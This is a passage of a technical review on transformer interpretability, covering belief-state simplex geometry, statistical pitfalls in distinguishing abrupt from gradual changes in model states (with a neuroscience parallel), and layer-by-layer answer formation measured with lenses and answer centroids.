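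The Mess3 process has three modes and three tokens, A, B and C. In the version that Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used, the process stays in its current mode with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the token that belongs to the mode it has arrived in with probability 0.85, and each of the other two tokens with probability 0.075. Let *T*^(x) be the table whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability of going from mode *i* to mode *j* and emitting token *x*. For staying in the first mode and emitting A, the entry is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. A predictor with belief η that sees token *x* moves to

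η′ = η*T*^(x) / (η*T*^(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. Here is what the rule gives for the sequence A, A, B, B:

| Tokens seen | First mode | Second mode | Third mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, A, B | 0.540 | 0.423 | 0.037 |
| A, A, B, B | 0.097 | 0.887 | 0.016 |

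The process is in only one mode at a time and switches abruptly. Beliefs about the current mode can be plotted in a triangle where each corner represents certainty in one mode. The belief takes two tokens to follow a switch, stopping near the middle of an edge after the first. Plotting the belief after every possible sequence gives a fractal pattern inside the triangle.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and states of 64 numbers to predict the next token of such sequences. They never showed it the modes or the beliefs. Afterwards they recorded its final-layer state *a* for every possible input, computed the correct belief *b* for the same input, and used linear regression to find the matrix *W* and offset *c* that minimise

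Σᵢ ‖*b*ᵢ − (*Wa*ᵢ + *c*)‖²

The projected states *Wa* + *c* reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

The figure still appeared in the other 80% of the inputs when the regression was fitted to only 20% of them. It disappeared when the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs, and the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) used PCA, which doesn't use the beliefs, on one-layer transformers trained on several versions of Mess3. They found much the same figure, though the states didn't quite lie in a plane. In one version, the first two principal components held 77% of the variance and the first three held 98%.

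The shape also depends on which part of the network is examined. In a one-layer network, Piotrowski and colleagues found a different fractal after attention but before the sub-network that follows it. Attention can sum separate corrections for each earlier token, but it can't account for interactions between those tokens, as the full update does. The sub-network then stretches and compresses this first fractal into the correct one. For another process, with five modes, Shai, Marzen and colleagues found the belief simplex only after joining the states of all layers. Some belief states for this process give the same next-token prediction and differ only in their predictions for later tokens, so the final layer can discard the difference. A network may therefore represent a simplex even if one layer doesn't show it.

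### A continuous space allows long steps

States can fill a simplex without answers drifting across it. Suppose the belief over three options is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and, for simplicity, the correct option never changes. Bayes' rule multiplies each probability by the *likelihood*, the probability of the new evidence if that option is correct, and then rescales.

Starting from a belief of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), likelihoods of (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) give products of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.005. Dividing by their sum, 0.135, gives a new belief of about (0.30, 0.67, 0.04), so the preferred option changes from the first to the second in one step. With likelihoods of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) instead, the products are 0.24, 0.04 and 0.03, and the new belief is about (0.77, 0.13, 0.10). The first step is almost twenty times as long as the second, although both happen in the same space and follow the same rule.

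The margin of the second option over the first starts at −2.08 nats. The strong evidence adds log(0.9/0.05) = 2.89, raising the margin to 0.81. Each piece of weak evidence adds log(0.4/0.3) = 0.29, so the answer flips only after eight pieces in a row, with the probabilities at about (0.42, 0.53, 0.05). A jump in this example reflects how much evidence one token provides. Finding that some inputs produce intermediate states doesn't mean that any particular flip stops at one.

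Equal steps along an edge of the simplex are equal changes in probability, whereas equal steps of the state at the model's output are equal changes in log-odds, leaving aside the final rescaling. A single straight path can't do both, because the log-odds at a corner would be infinite. If the state moved along an edge at constant speed, the margin would change slowly in the middle and fast near the ends, which is the opposite of the distortion the sigmoid produces.

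### From three modes to natural text

The toy processes have three to five modes and two or three tokens. Shai, Marzen and colleagues point out that a belief simplex for natural language would need more dimensions than a language model's internal state has, so the model could hold it only in compressed form.

A model could compress its belief by splitting it into parts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with a belief that varies in two dimensions, and gave every combination of their outputs its own token. A joint belief over all five would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10. During training, the model's states shrank to about 10 dimensions, with a subspace for each process at right angles to the others. The result held even in wider models with room for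 all 242. If large models do the same, the choice among a question's options could have a small simplex of its own, whatever else the state contains. The shape might not be a simplex, though. Two of the five processes had beliefs that fill a rounder shape, and the research group Simplex, which did much of this work, wrote in a 2025 progress report that beliefs in general lie in many kinds of convex sets (shapes without dents).

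A second complication comes from text that has many kinds of source. Ray, Riechers and Shai (2026) trained transformers on sequences that came entirely from one of two Mess3 processes with different settings, chosen at random. The predictor has to work out which process is running and also which mode it is in. Its belief is a list of six probabilities,

η = (*w*₁*b*₁, *w*₂*b*₂)

where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the probabilities of the two processes and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the beliefs about the modes within each. As evidence for the first process builds up, its triangle grows and the other shrinks toward zero, so that each traces out a cone. A linear map from the model's states recovered these beliefs on new sequences with an *R*² of about 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. For an untrained network it was already about 0.45, which is a useful warning about how much a linear fit can find in a random one.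 In the cones, a point can travel a long way without any change in which mode is more likely, simply because the whole triangle is shrinking. An option simplex might behave the same way while a model is still working out what kind of question it faces. Dividing by the total weight, here *w*₁ or *w*₂, separates the two kinds of movement.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) moved this approach closer to real language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it, token by token, along one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average and then moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A new transformer with 110 million parameters was then trained on the text alone. A linear probe on its states recovered the best possible belief about the active direction with an *R*² of 0.49.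 The probe identified the active direction correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. The transformer's states therefore contained the belief, but in a much noisier form than in Mess3.

Jerpelea also found that centroids can mislead. The eight centroids formed a ring in the first two principal components, in the right order. But just after a switch, a state still carries traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour on the ring, and averaging mixes those traces into the centroid. When Jerpelea averaged only over the part of each document before the first switch, the ring disappeared from those two components. A weaker ring remained in another plane, where it explained 38% of the variation among the centroids and fitted the true order better than any of the 2,519 alternative orders. Centroids of answers can be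 blurred in the same way if the states are taken just after the model changes its answer.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that, in a pretrained language model, states encoding beliefs about streams of numbers lie on surfaces that can be strongly curved. If the surface is curved, the straight line between two centroids may pass through places where no real state lies. It is not yet known whether the same holds for ordinary text, partly because a continuous quantity to measure against is harder to find there.

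### A search for triangles in Gemma-2-9B

These experiments all start with a known variable. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for simplexes without knowing in advance what they might represent. The search was in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model trained on ordinary text.

Levinson started the search with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The one for layer 20 has 16,384 features, with about 68 active at a typical token. Each feature has a direction in state space, and Levinson grouped features whose directions lie in a common low-dimensional subspace, once into 512 clusters and once into 768. For every token at which a cluster was active, he kept only that cluster's contribution to the state.

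He then applied *archetypal analysis*, which looks for a small number of extreme points, or archetypes, such that every data point is close to a weighted average of them. Unlike a centroid, which sits in the middle of a group, an archetype sits at the edge of the data. Levinson used a neural version called AANet, which can also fit curved shapes, and tried between two and seven archetypes, or corners, for each cluster. He looked for an elbow, the number of corners after which another barely improves the fit. On a toy model that combined five known processes, the pipeline recovered all five, with *R*² values from 0.31 to 0.89. In Gemma it produced 13 clusters for closer study, 11 with three corners and two with four.

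A good fit is weak evidence of a simplex, because AANet's training pushes its coordinates into one whatever the data. The main danger is what Levinson calls a *tiling artefact*. For example, three features might respond to the opening, middle and end of a document. Together they span a triangle, and each covers its own patch like a tile. The model need not represent any mixture of the three, and whichever feature is active already contains all the useful information.

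Levinson's test compares the barycentric coordinates with the best single feature in the cluster. For each of 50 next tokens whose probability varies the most, one linear model predicts the token's log-probability from the coordinates, and others predict it from each feature alone. If the coordinates describe a real mixture, they should predict better. He ran this test on samples near the corners and again on samples from the interior, and did the same for three *null clusters*, random groups of features that had passed the same geometric screening. Five real clusters passed at least one of the tests:

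| Cluster and its approximate theme | Tokens where coordinates win, near corners | Tokens where coordinates win, interior |
|---|---|---|
| 512_181, word type | 100% | 100% |
| 512_229, complexity of syntax | 100% | 58% |
| 512_504, syntactic role | 0% | 100% |
| 512_471, grammatical person and complexity | 0% | 84% |
| 768_596, grammatical person | 98% | 16% |
| Three null clusters | 0%, 6%, 22% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

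According to one caption in the paper, one null cluster passes in the interior, but according to the text, none do. The numbers under that caption agree with the text, since all three null clusters have a win rate of zero and a *p*-value of 1.00 in the interior.

The difference between five passes among the real clusters and none among the null clusters could be due to chance. If the five passes were distributed at random among the 16 clusters, none would fall on the three null clusters about 29% of the time. Two of the null clusters also have around 50 features each, compared with at most 26 in a real cluster, so their best single feature is chosen from more candidates and is harder to beat. On the other hand, the test favors the coordinates over a single feature, because three coordinates that add up to one contain two free numbers and a single feature has only one. A comparison with the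 best pair of features would be fairer. Levinson acknowledges that the strongest cluster, 512_181, may beat its best feature by pooling several overlapping distinctions. Near the corners, its coordinates reach an average *R*² of 0.61, against 0.54 for the best feature.

Steering experiments don't settle whether the options sit at the corners of a simplex. Levinson pushed the model's internal state toward a chosen corner and had another language model judge whether the continuation fitted that corner's description. Only eight real clusters had corners with clear enough descriptions to test. They scored from 0.118 to 0.419, while the null clusters scored from 0.150 to 0.358, and only one real cluster scored higher than the best null cluster.

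That cluster was 768_596, the only one to pass both the prediction test and this comparison. Its corners seem to correspond to third-person, first-person and second-person text. Steering worked between the first two. Of the 10,536 samples near any corner, 8,258 were near the third, but a judge could rarely recognise its theme there, so it may just be where text ends up by default. In the interior, the coordinates predicted nothing (an *R*² of −0.003, against 0.093 for the best feature). The results look more like a contrast between two corners than a triangle whose interior the model uses, and an answer that shifted gradually would have to cross that interior.

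### Categories as corners at the output

Another line of work finds simplexes in the geometry of the output. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) treats a category such as "bird" as a vector that raises the probability of all bird words without changing their relative probabilities. Alternatives such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish then form a shape with one corner for each. According to a poster for the same work, *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, *k* such vectors form a simplex with *k* corners if, roughly, for every set of probabilities for the categories, some state can produce it. Park, Choe and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 and found the predicted shapes.

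The mathematics describes the last layer and the output vectors, and the paper sets aside the model's internal structure. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique first posted in December 2024, makes the more basic objection that almost any set of categories will form a simplex, because a handful of points in a space of 2,048 dimensions practically never line up. It repeats the analysis with five categories filled with unrelated objects and gets simplexes again. It also gets them for animal categories when random numbers replace the trained output vectors.

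In a reply to an earlier version of the critique, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, Park argued that the contribution was to give each category a vector with a definite length. The theory predicts that a category's words should cluster tightly at its corner, though he acknowledged that in practice they are "slightly dispersed". This is a more substantive claim than that the corners exist, but it covers only the positions of word vectors and doesn't describe how a model's state moves as it chooses among the words.

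### What the options of a question would have to show

None of these studies uses the answer options of an ordinary question as the corners. The toy models track the modes of a process, and Levinson's clusters seem to concern grammar and style. No one has shown that options A, B, C and D form a simplex inside a large language model, or that a change from one answer to another moves through it.

The simplex could be tested on questions where the model is split, provided they weren't used to compute the centroids. If the model gives A and B about half the probability each, its state at the layer in question should lie near the middle of the edge between their centroids. Models do produce near-ties, so some final-layer states certainly have a margin near zero. But a zero margin only places a state somewhere on the boundary surface, and the state could still be far from that edge.

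A simplex built from thousands of questions describes where states tend to lie, but an answer changes within a single question, so the path the state takes needs separate evidence. A state moving from A to B might follow the edge between them, cut through the middle of the simplex, or leave the simplex and return near B's corner. Barycentric coordinates can't distinguish these paths unless the distance from the simplex is also reported, because projection assigns coordinates even to a state far from it.

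## How to tell a jump from a drift in measured trajectories

A *trajectory* is the series of positions a state takes at each step, such as its margin after every layer or token of reasoning. The way researchers average, scale, sample and line up these positions can make a drift look like a jump, or the reverse.

### Averages over many runs

Suppose there are 100 runs of 100 steps each. In the first run, the state jumps from the centroid of A (position 0) to the centroid of B (position 1) at step 1, in the second run at step 2, and so on. After 30 steps, 30 runs are at 1 and 70 are at 0, so the average position is 0.30. After 50 steps it is 0.50. The average rises in a straight line, although no run was ever between 0 and 1. It would rise in exactly the same way if all 100 runs had drifted by 0.01 per step.

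At step 50, each jumping run is at either 0 or 1, while the drifting runs are all at 0.50. A histogram of individual runs at each step can therefore distinguish jumps from drift even when the averages are the same.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found that trained models can fall into separate groups by performance. They randomly reset the last attention layer and output table of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, then trained it further, and repeated this 80 times. When a tenth of the training data came from a multiple-choice test, some copies ended near 0% accuracy on that test and others at 25% or more, where 25% is the score expected from guessing in a valid format. The two groups remained when they measured loss, which is continuous, instead of accuracy. In their experiments on addition, the average accuracy rose fairly smoothly with model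 size, while the most common accuracy jumped.

Averaging over questions can also hide jumps. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split a smooth training curve into curves for groups of similar examples and found abrupt improvements that were not visible in the original curve. Even a single run involves some averaging, because a position along one direction is a weighted sum of thousands of numbers. If those numbers jump one after another, the sum changes gradually, so the state has drifted by the definition used here even though each of its components jumped.

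### Readings through a threshold

The opposite error is to mistake a gradual shift for a jump because the measurement applies a threshold. If B's margin over A rises by 0.1 nats at each of 100 steps, from −5 to +5, a record of only the preferred answer shows a single switch from A to B halfway through.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this effect to explain why some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models get larger. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It gets an answer of *L* tokens entirely right with probability *p*^*L*:

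| Probability per token | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tokens all right | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Ten tokens all right | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The top row rises evenly, but the last step in the bottom row adds 0.65. A small test makes the jump look sharper, because with 100 questions an accuracy of 0.1% usually shows up as zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, GPT-3 models' sudden gains in arithmetic became gradual. More than 92% of the sudden abilities others had reported on a large collection of tasks came from two measures. One was exact match, and the other was whether the right option had the highest probability, which is also the rule that defines an answer flip.

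A continuous measure doesn't always remove the jump, as the two groups of Qwen models show. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also describes an experiment on learning facts from mixed data in which the loss still had sharp transitions.

A flip puts a lower limit on how far the output has moved. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) proves that an option leading the runner-up by a probability gap *g* can lose first place only if at least *g*/2 of the total probability moves between options. If A has 0.90 and B has 0.05 before a step, and B leads after it, at least 0.425 of the probability moved in that step. If A had 0.51 and B had 0.49, the limit is 0.01, and the flip is almost no evidence of a jump. Reports of a flip should therefore include the gap just before it.

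### Distances, centroids and classifiers

Probability and log-odds can give opposite impressions of the same path, as explained earlier. Distances between states can also mislead, because each layer adds to the running sum and states often grow longer with depth. In an invented example, a state turns 15° at each of six layers, moving from A's direction to B's, and doubles in length each time. Measured in raw distance, the last layer accounts for 51% of the path. If every state is first rescaled to length one, each layer accounts for 17%.

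The rescaled distance is closer to the next layer's input, since most current models rescale a state before each layer processes it. But dividing by the spread of states at each layer can also make a tiny movement look like a jump wherever that spread is small.

Assigning each state to its nearest centroid also applies a threshold. Suppose 100 states all move from 45% to 55% of the way from centroid A to centroid B. The share nearest to B rises from 0% to 100%, though each state covered only a tenth of the distance. Rana reports a one-layer rise in readability that is measured partly with this kind of threshold, so readers also need the distances to interpret it.

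A trained classifier gives a continuous score, but researchers usually train a separate classifier for each layer, and the scale of each one's scores is partly arbitrary. If the classes separate perfectly, training can keep increasing the weights, and so the log-odds, until a penalty or stopping rule limits them. A drop in score from 8 at one layer to 4 at the next therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model's preference for an answer weakened.

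Using one classifier for all steps keeps the units the same, but then a change in how the model represents its preference can look like a change in the preference. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* describes a model of brain activity in which this can happen. A hidden quantity *z* accumulates evidence gradually between −*B* and *B*. Each neuron's firing rate depends on *w* · *z*, and its weight *w* takes a new value as soon as *z* reaches either limit, which is the moment of commitment. The firing rates can then jump even though *z* moves smoothly. To check for this, researchers can train a classifier at one step and test it at all the others.

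### Sampling and alignment

Wide sampling intervals can make a drift look like a jump, and so can large steps in the process itself. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a small model to complete particular sentences. For one sentence, a probability stayed near 0.5 for nine training steps and then rose to 0.95 in a single step. Another sentence changed gradually at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ but jumped at 3 × 10⁻⁵, because a higher learning rate moves the model further at each step.

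Wide intervals can also hide brief reversals. Checking every ten sentences can miss an answer that changes from A to B and back within three. Checking more often creates another problem if the answers are sampled, as they were when Datta and colleagues forced an answer after each sentence. If a state gives A and B equal probability of one half, consecutive samples will differ half the time even if the state never changes. The margin avoids this problem because it isn't sampled.

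Automatic detection of jumps still requires a choice of scale. The user sets a penalty that the method applies for every *changepoint*, a place where the series seems to change its behaviour. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026), raising the penalty lowered the number of changepoints from 22 to 12 to 5. The paper treats each changepoint as a candidate that a change in some other measurement must confirm.

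In many studies, researchers align runs on the moment of change before averaging them, to avoid the false ramp. This can produce a false jump. For example, if a position wanders for 100 steps, each drawn at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its largest single-step rise will be about 2.5 on average. If a researcher aligns many such runs on their largest rises and averages them, the other steps nearly cancel. The plot shows a flat line, a rise of about 2.5 and another flat line, although the data are pure noise.

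Aligning trajectories on the flip produces a milder form of the same bias. A step that crosses the boundary upward must be a rise, and large rises are more likely to cross it than small ones. In the random walk above, the steps that cross upward average about 1.25, compared with zero for all steps. One remedy is to find the moment of change in one set of measurements and plot a different set. For example, a researcher could align runs at the moment the printed answer changes, plot a layer's state around that moment, and compare the result with runs aligned at random moments.

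### The dispute over parietal neurons

Neuroscientists have argued over the same question for a decade, using data from the lateral intraparietal area, a region of the monkey brain involved in eye movements. A monkey watches a cloud of dots, some of which move together, and looks left or right to report their direction. Averaged over many trials, the firing rates of many neurons in this area ramp up before one choice and down before the other. Researchers had widely interpreted this ramping as the gradual accumulation of evidence.

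In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015) pointed out that steps at different times would give the same averages as gradual ramps. They fitted two models to single trials from 40 neurons. In the *ramping model*, the firing rate follows a random walk with a steady trend until it reaches an upper limit. In the *stepping model*, the rate starts at a neutral level and switches once, at a random time, to a high or low level. Both models explained the average rates well (*R*² was 0.78 for ramping and 0.94 for stepping), so the averages could hardly distinguish them. Stepping did better for 31 of the 40 neurons on a score that rewards fit and penalises flexibility. Plots aligned on the inferred steps also looked like clean steps, but Latimer and colleagues noted that these plots alone didn't rule out ramping.

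In *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"* (2016), Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues objected to the comparison because the stepping model could place its change at any time, while the ramping model always had to start at the same moment. The trials lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, and the monkey probably used only 70 to 310 milliseconds to decide. The comparison would therefore classify a short ramp at an unpredictable time as a step. *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* (2016) defended the narrower claim that stepping gave the better statistical description for most of the neurons.

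A second flaw was that the ramping model's random walk stopped at an upper limit but had no lower one. After strong evidence for the other side, the model therefore predicted almost no activity, whereas real neurons kept firing at about 10 spikes per second. Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, simulated data from the ramping model, and the comparison correctly favoured ramping in all but one case. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same simulations, the comparison strongly favoured stepping, although the data contained no steps. The original test on simulated data had missed this problem because its simulations did not include this baseline firing.

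In *No cause for pause*, Latimer, Huk and Pillow tried a ramping model with a baseline and found that stepping and ramping each fitted about half the neurons better. Zoltowski et al. (2019), in *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, found a similar split with a richer ramping model, but for many neurons this model needed a random walk with very large random movements. A random walk that can cover most of the distance in one movement behaves like a jump, so the fitted sizes of the movements are more informative than which model fits better.

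Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024), in *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, later recorded 54 to 203 neurons at once in each session and combined their activity into one signal per trial. They found one set of weights by fitting the signal to a ramp, which could favor a gradual change, but the first principal component and a plain average of selected neurons gave similar traces. The signal's variance across trials grew with time, and the correlations between its values at earlier and later moments were close to those of a random walk.

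Those two statistics can't rule out jumps, however. If each run starts at 0 and jumps once, at a random time between 0 and *T*, to +1 or −1 with equal chance, the variance at time *t* is the share of runs that have already jumped, *t*/*T*. The covariance between two times *s* and *t* is the share that had jumped by the earlier one, min(*s*, *t*)/*T*. A random walk has the same variance and covariance, up to a constant factor. Latimer, Huk and Pillow also found that an analysis of covariance did not reliably separate the two kinds of model in their data.

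Steinemann and colleagues also tested whether the signal was related to the decision. On trials where the monkey took at least 670 milliseconds to respond, the signal during the first 550 milliseconds predicted the choice and the response time, with increasing accuracy over that period. A later reading accounted for much of what earlier readings had predicted, as expected if evidence accumulates. These results show that the signal matters for the choice, though early jumps on some trials could produce a similar pattern.

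An older experiment that Shadlen and colleagues cite distinguishes jumps from gradual shifts more directly. Monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each supporting one side by a known amount. Single neurons changed their firing rates by graded amounts after each shape. If neurons stepped only once, later shapes should have had less effect on average, since more neurons would already have stepped, but the effect didn't shrink. Talluri and Nienborg (2024), in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, consider the population-level evidence for gradual accumulation strong, but allow that individual neurons might behave differently.

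### A fair test for language models

Language models are easier to measure than neurons. A researcher can read every number in a model's state directly, whereas a neuron's underlying firing rate has to be inferred from scattered spikes. The researcher can also return to any point in a run and continue it differently. There is therefore little reason to rely on averages, and the analysis should start with the trajectories of single runs, in both log-odds and probability, along a direction fitted on other questions.

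Telling a jump from a drift also requires a *null model*, which describes what the trajectories would look like without a jump. The simplest null model spreads the movement evenly, so that each of 100 steps carries 1% of it. But real trajectories are noisy, and noise can produce large steps even in a steady drift. If the margin rises by an average of 0.1 nats per step, with a standard deviation of 1 nat, it gains about 10 nats over the run, but the largest single step is about 2.6 nats. That is about a quarter of the net movement and 26 times the average step. Researchers should therefore compare the largest observed step with the largest steps in many simulated drifts of the same length and noise. For change across layers, it also helps to compare against questions whose answer stays the same, because some layers may move every state a long way.

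Length affects other statistics too. A random walk of *n* equal steps typically ends about √*n* steps from its start, so the ratio of net movement to path length is about 0.10 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. The longer walk looks less direct, though both walks follow the same rule. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, found that the length of the reasoning strongly affects such measures in real models, and argue that comparisons must correct for it. States also change because the text moves from setting up a problem to concluding it. Okcu and colleagues checked for this and report that this progress did not fully explain the changes they saw around commitment.

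The next part is a direct comparison of step and ramp models. For the margin *m* at step *t*, with noise ε, they can be as simple as

step: *m*ₜ = *a* + ε before time τ, and *b* + ε from τ on

ramp: *m*ₜ = *a* + ε until *t*₀, then a straight line to *b* at *t*₁, and *b* + ε afterwards

Here the ramp has a free start, a free end and a constant level on either side, which the first ramping model of the neurons lacked. The step model is the special case in which the ramp lasts one step, so the ramp model always fits at least as well on the data used for fitting. The two models therefore have to be compared on held-out data, such as blocks of steps left out of each run. Blocks are better than single steps because neighbouring steps often share the same noise. The fitted duration *t*₁ − *t*₀ is at least as informative as which model fits better, because a change that takes 2 of 100 steps and one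 that takes 60 are both ramps, but only the second gives much warning.

Before trusting the result, researchers should run the comparison on simulated steps and ramps that include features both models leave out, such as a slow trend or a few extreme values. They should also consider mixtures, such as the combination of continuous movement and switching regimes in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*. Its equation for the state *h* is

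d*h* = μ(*h*, *Z*) d*t* + *B*(*h*, *Z*) d*W*

where μ is the trend, *B* sets the size of the random movements d*W*, and *Z* is the hidden regime. Neither the pure step nor the pure ramp describes such a process well.

Finally, in a drift, the intermediate states have to occur and behave as intermediate. A histogram of margins at each step shows whether single runs pass through the middle or skip it. To test how a halfway state behaves, a researcher can stop a run midway between A and B and let the model continue from there many times. If the state is a real mixture, about half the continuations should end in A, and a little added evidence should tip the balance more easily than it does near either end. If nearly all continuations end in B, the answer was already settled as B, and the halfway reading reflects only the direction chosen for the measurement.

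## How the answer forms from layer to layer

Before the first layer, the state at the last position of a prompt represents only the last token, which is often a colon or formatting mark that every question shares. After the last layer, the state at that position determines the answer. The information that distinguishes one answer from another must enter the state between these two points, so researchers record the state after every layer to see whether that information enters all at once or gradually.

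### Reading an unfinished state

Each layer adds an update *F* to the state, so the final state is the state after layer ℓ plus all the updates that follow:

*h*_L = *h*_ℓ + *F*_ℓ₊₁ + … + *F*_L

The logit lens sets those later updates to zero. It applies the final rescaling *g* and the unembedding matrix *W*_U directly to the unfinished state:

LogitLens(*h*_ℓ) = *W*_U · *g*(*h*_ℓ)

This gives the logits the model would produce if it stopped at layer ℓ. The shortcut works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it fails on several other models. At more than half of the layers in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top-ranked token was often the one the model had last read. One reason is that the updates from the skipped layers don't average to zero. Another is that models represent the same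 information in different directions at different layers.

Their *tuned lens* tries to correct for both problems:

TunedLens(*h*_ℓ) = LogitLens(*A*_ℓ*h*_ℓ + *b*_ℓ)

The matrix *A*_ℓ maps the directions of layer ℓ to those of the last layer, and the vector *b*_ℓ approximates the average of the missing updates. Training adjusts both to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. Because the target is the model's own output, training does little to make the lens compute correct answers that the model doesn't give.

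The choice of lens affects when an answer seems to appear. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the logit lens decoded middle layers with an accuracy of 0.05 to 0.08, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 for a tuned lens. In one worked example, the first sign of the model's completion appeared six layers earlier with the tuned lens.

Even a good readout can find the answer at an earlier layer than the model can use it. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models short Python programs whose result was a single digit. They trained a linear probe to find the correct digit in each layer's state. They also transplanted each state into a prompt without the program and tested whether the model's remaining layers could produce the digit. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe succeeded an average of 10.7 layers earlier than the model's own layers did,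 or about 38% of the network's depth. Two studies that use different readouts can therefore report very different onset layers for the same model without contradicting each other.

### Smooth and abrupt results from the same lens

Belrose and colleagues report that predictions on ordinary text "converge smoothly" to the final output. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, used the same kind of lens on five models answering multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets, and found an abrupt change. The average probability of the letter a model eventually chose stayed low for many layers and then rose steeply, at similar layers for right and wrong answers.

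The two results are compatible because they average over different things. Ordinary text mixes easy tokens with hard ones. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that models settle on punctuation and function words several layers before nouns and verbs. An average over all these tokens will be smooth even if each prediction changes suddenly. Averaging over questions would blur jumps at different layers, so the steep curve that Kim and colleagues found means that the answers to many questions change at about the same depth. But they plotted probability, and the sigmoid makes even a steady rise in the margin look steep around a tie, so the curve doesn't show that the margin itself jumps.

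Gupta and colleagues also found that models answer multiple-choice questions in two stages. In the first half of the network, the valid letters rise to the top of the tuned lens's ranking, whichever of them is correct. In the second half, the top letter changes repeatedly before it stabilizes. To test this without a lens, they inserted the internal state from a question about whether a text was positive or negative into a run on a four-option question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter from A to D when they inserted the state in early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in later layers. A margin between A and B in the first few layers therefore compares two tokens that aren't yet leading candidates for the answer.

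The change tends to appear even later with the logit lens. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that in reasoning models, the answer's probability is near chance in early layers, increases through the middle layers and often rises sharply near the output. Part of that late rise may be an artifact of the lens, which can only detect an answer once it lies along the output directions.

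### Answer centroids and readability

Rana avoids the output vocabulary and compares states with each other. The 2,256 questions come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and have 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. The same country can be the answer to a question about a person's citizenship, the location of a town or the origin of a film, and each question has up to three wordings. At each layer, the *answer centroid* of an answer *a* is

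*c*_a = (1/|*Q*_a|) Σ *h*_q, summed over the questions *q* in *Q*_a

where *Q*_a is the set of training questions that the model answered with *a*, rightly or wrongly. If a model wrongly answers "Chile", that question counts toward Chile's centroid. The centroids come from questions about one half of the subjects and all results from questions about the other half, so two wordings of the same question never fall on both sides.

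*Readability* is the share of test questions whose state lies nearest to the centroid of the answer the model gave, among answers of the same kind. The nearest centroid is the one that minimises

‖*W*(*h*_q) − *W*(*c*_a)‖

Here *W* is a *whitening*, which keeps the 128 strongest principal components and rescales each to the same variance. Without it, a few dimensions with very large values would determine every distance. Guessing would give a readability of 4% for countries and 10% for sports.

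The onset layer is the first layer where readability reaches the midpoint between chance level and its highest value. Rana chooses it using the training questions, which avoids the false jumps that come from aligning data on their own largest rise.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 32 | 28 | 42 | 16 |
| Onset layer | 15 | 20 | 26 | 10 |
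| Depth of onset | 47% | 71% | 62% | 62% |
| Readability one layer earlier | 32% | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Readability at onset | 71% | 67% | 83% | 74% |
| Peak readability | 94% | 92% | 92% | 86% |

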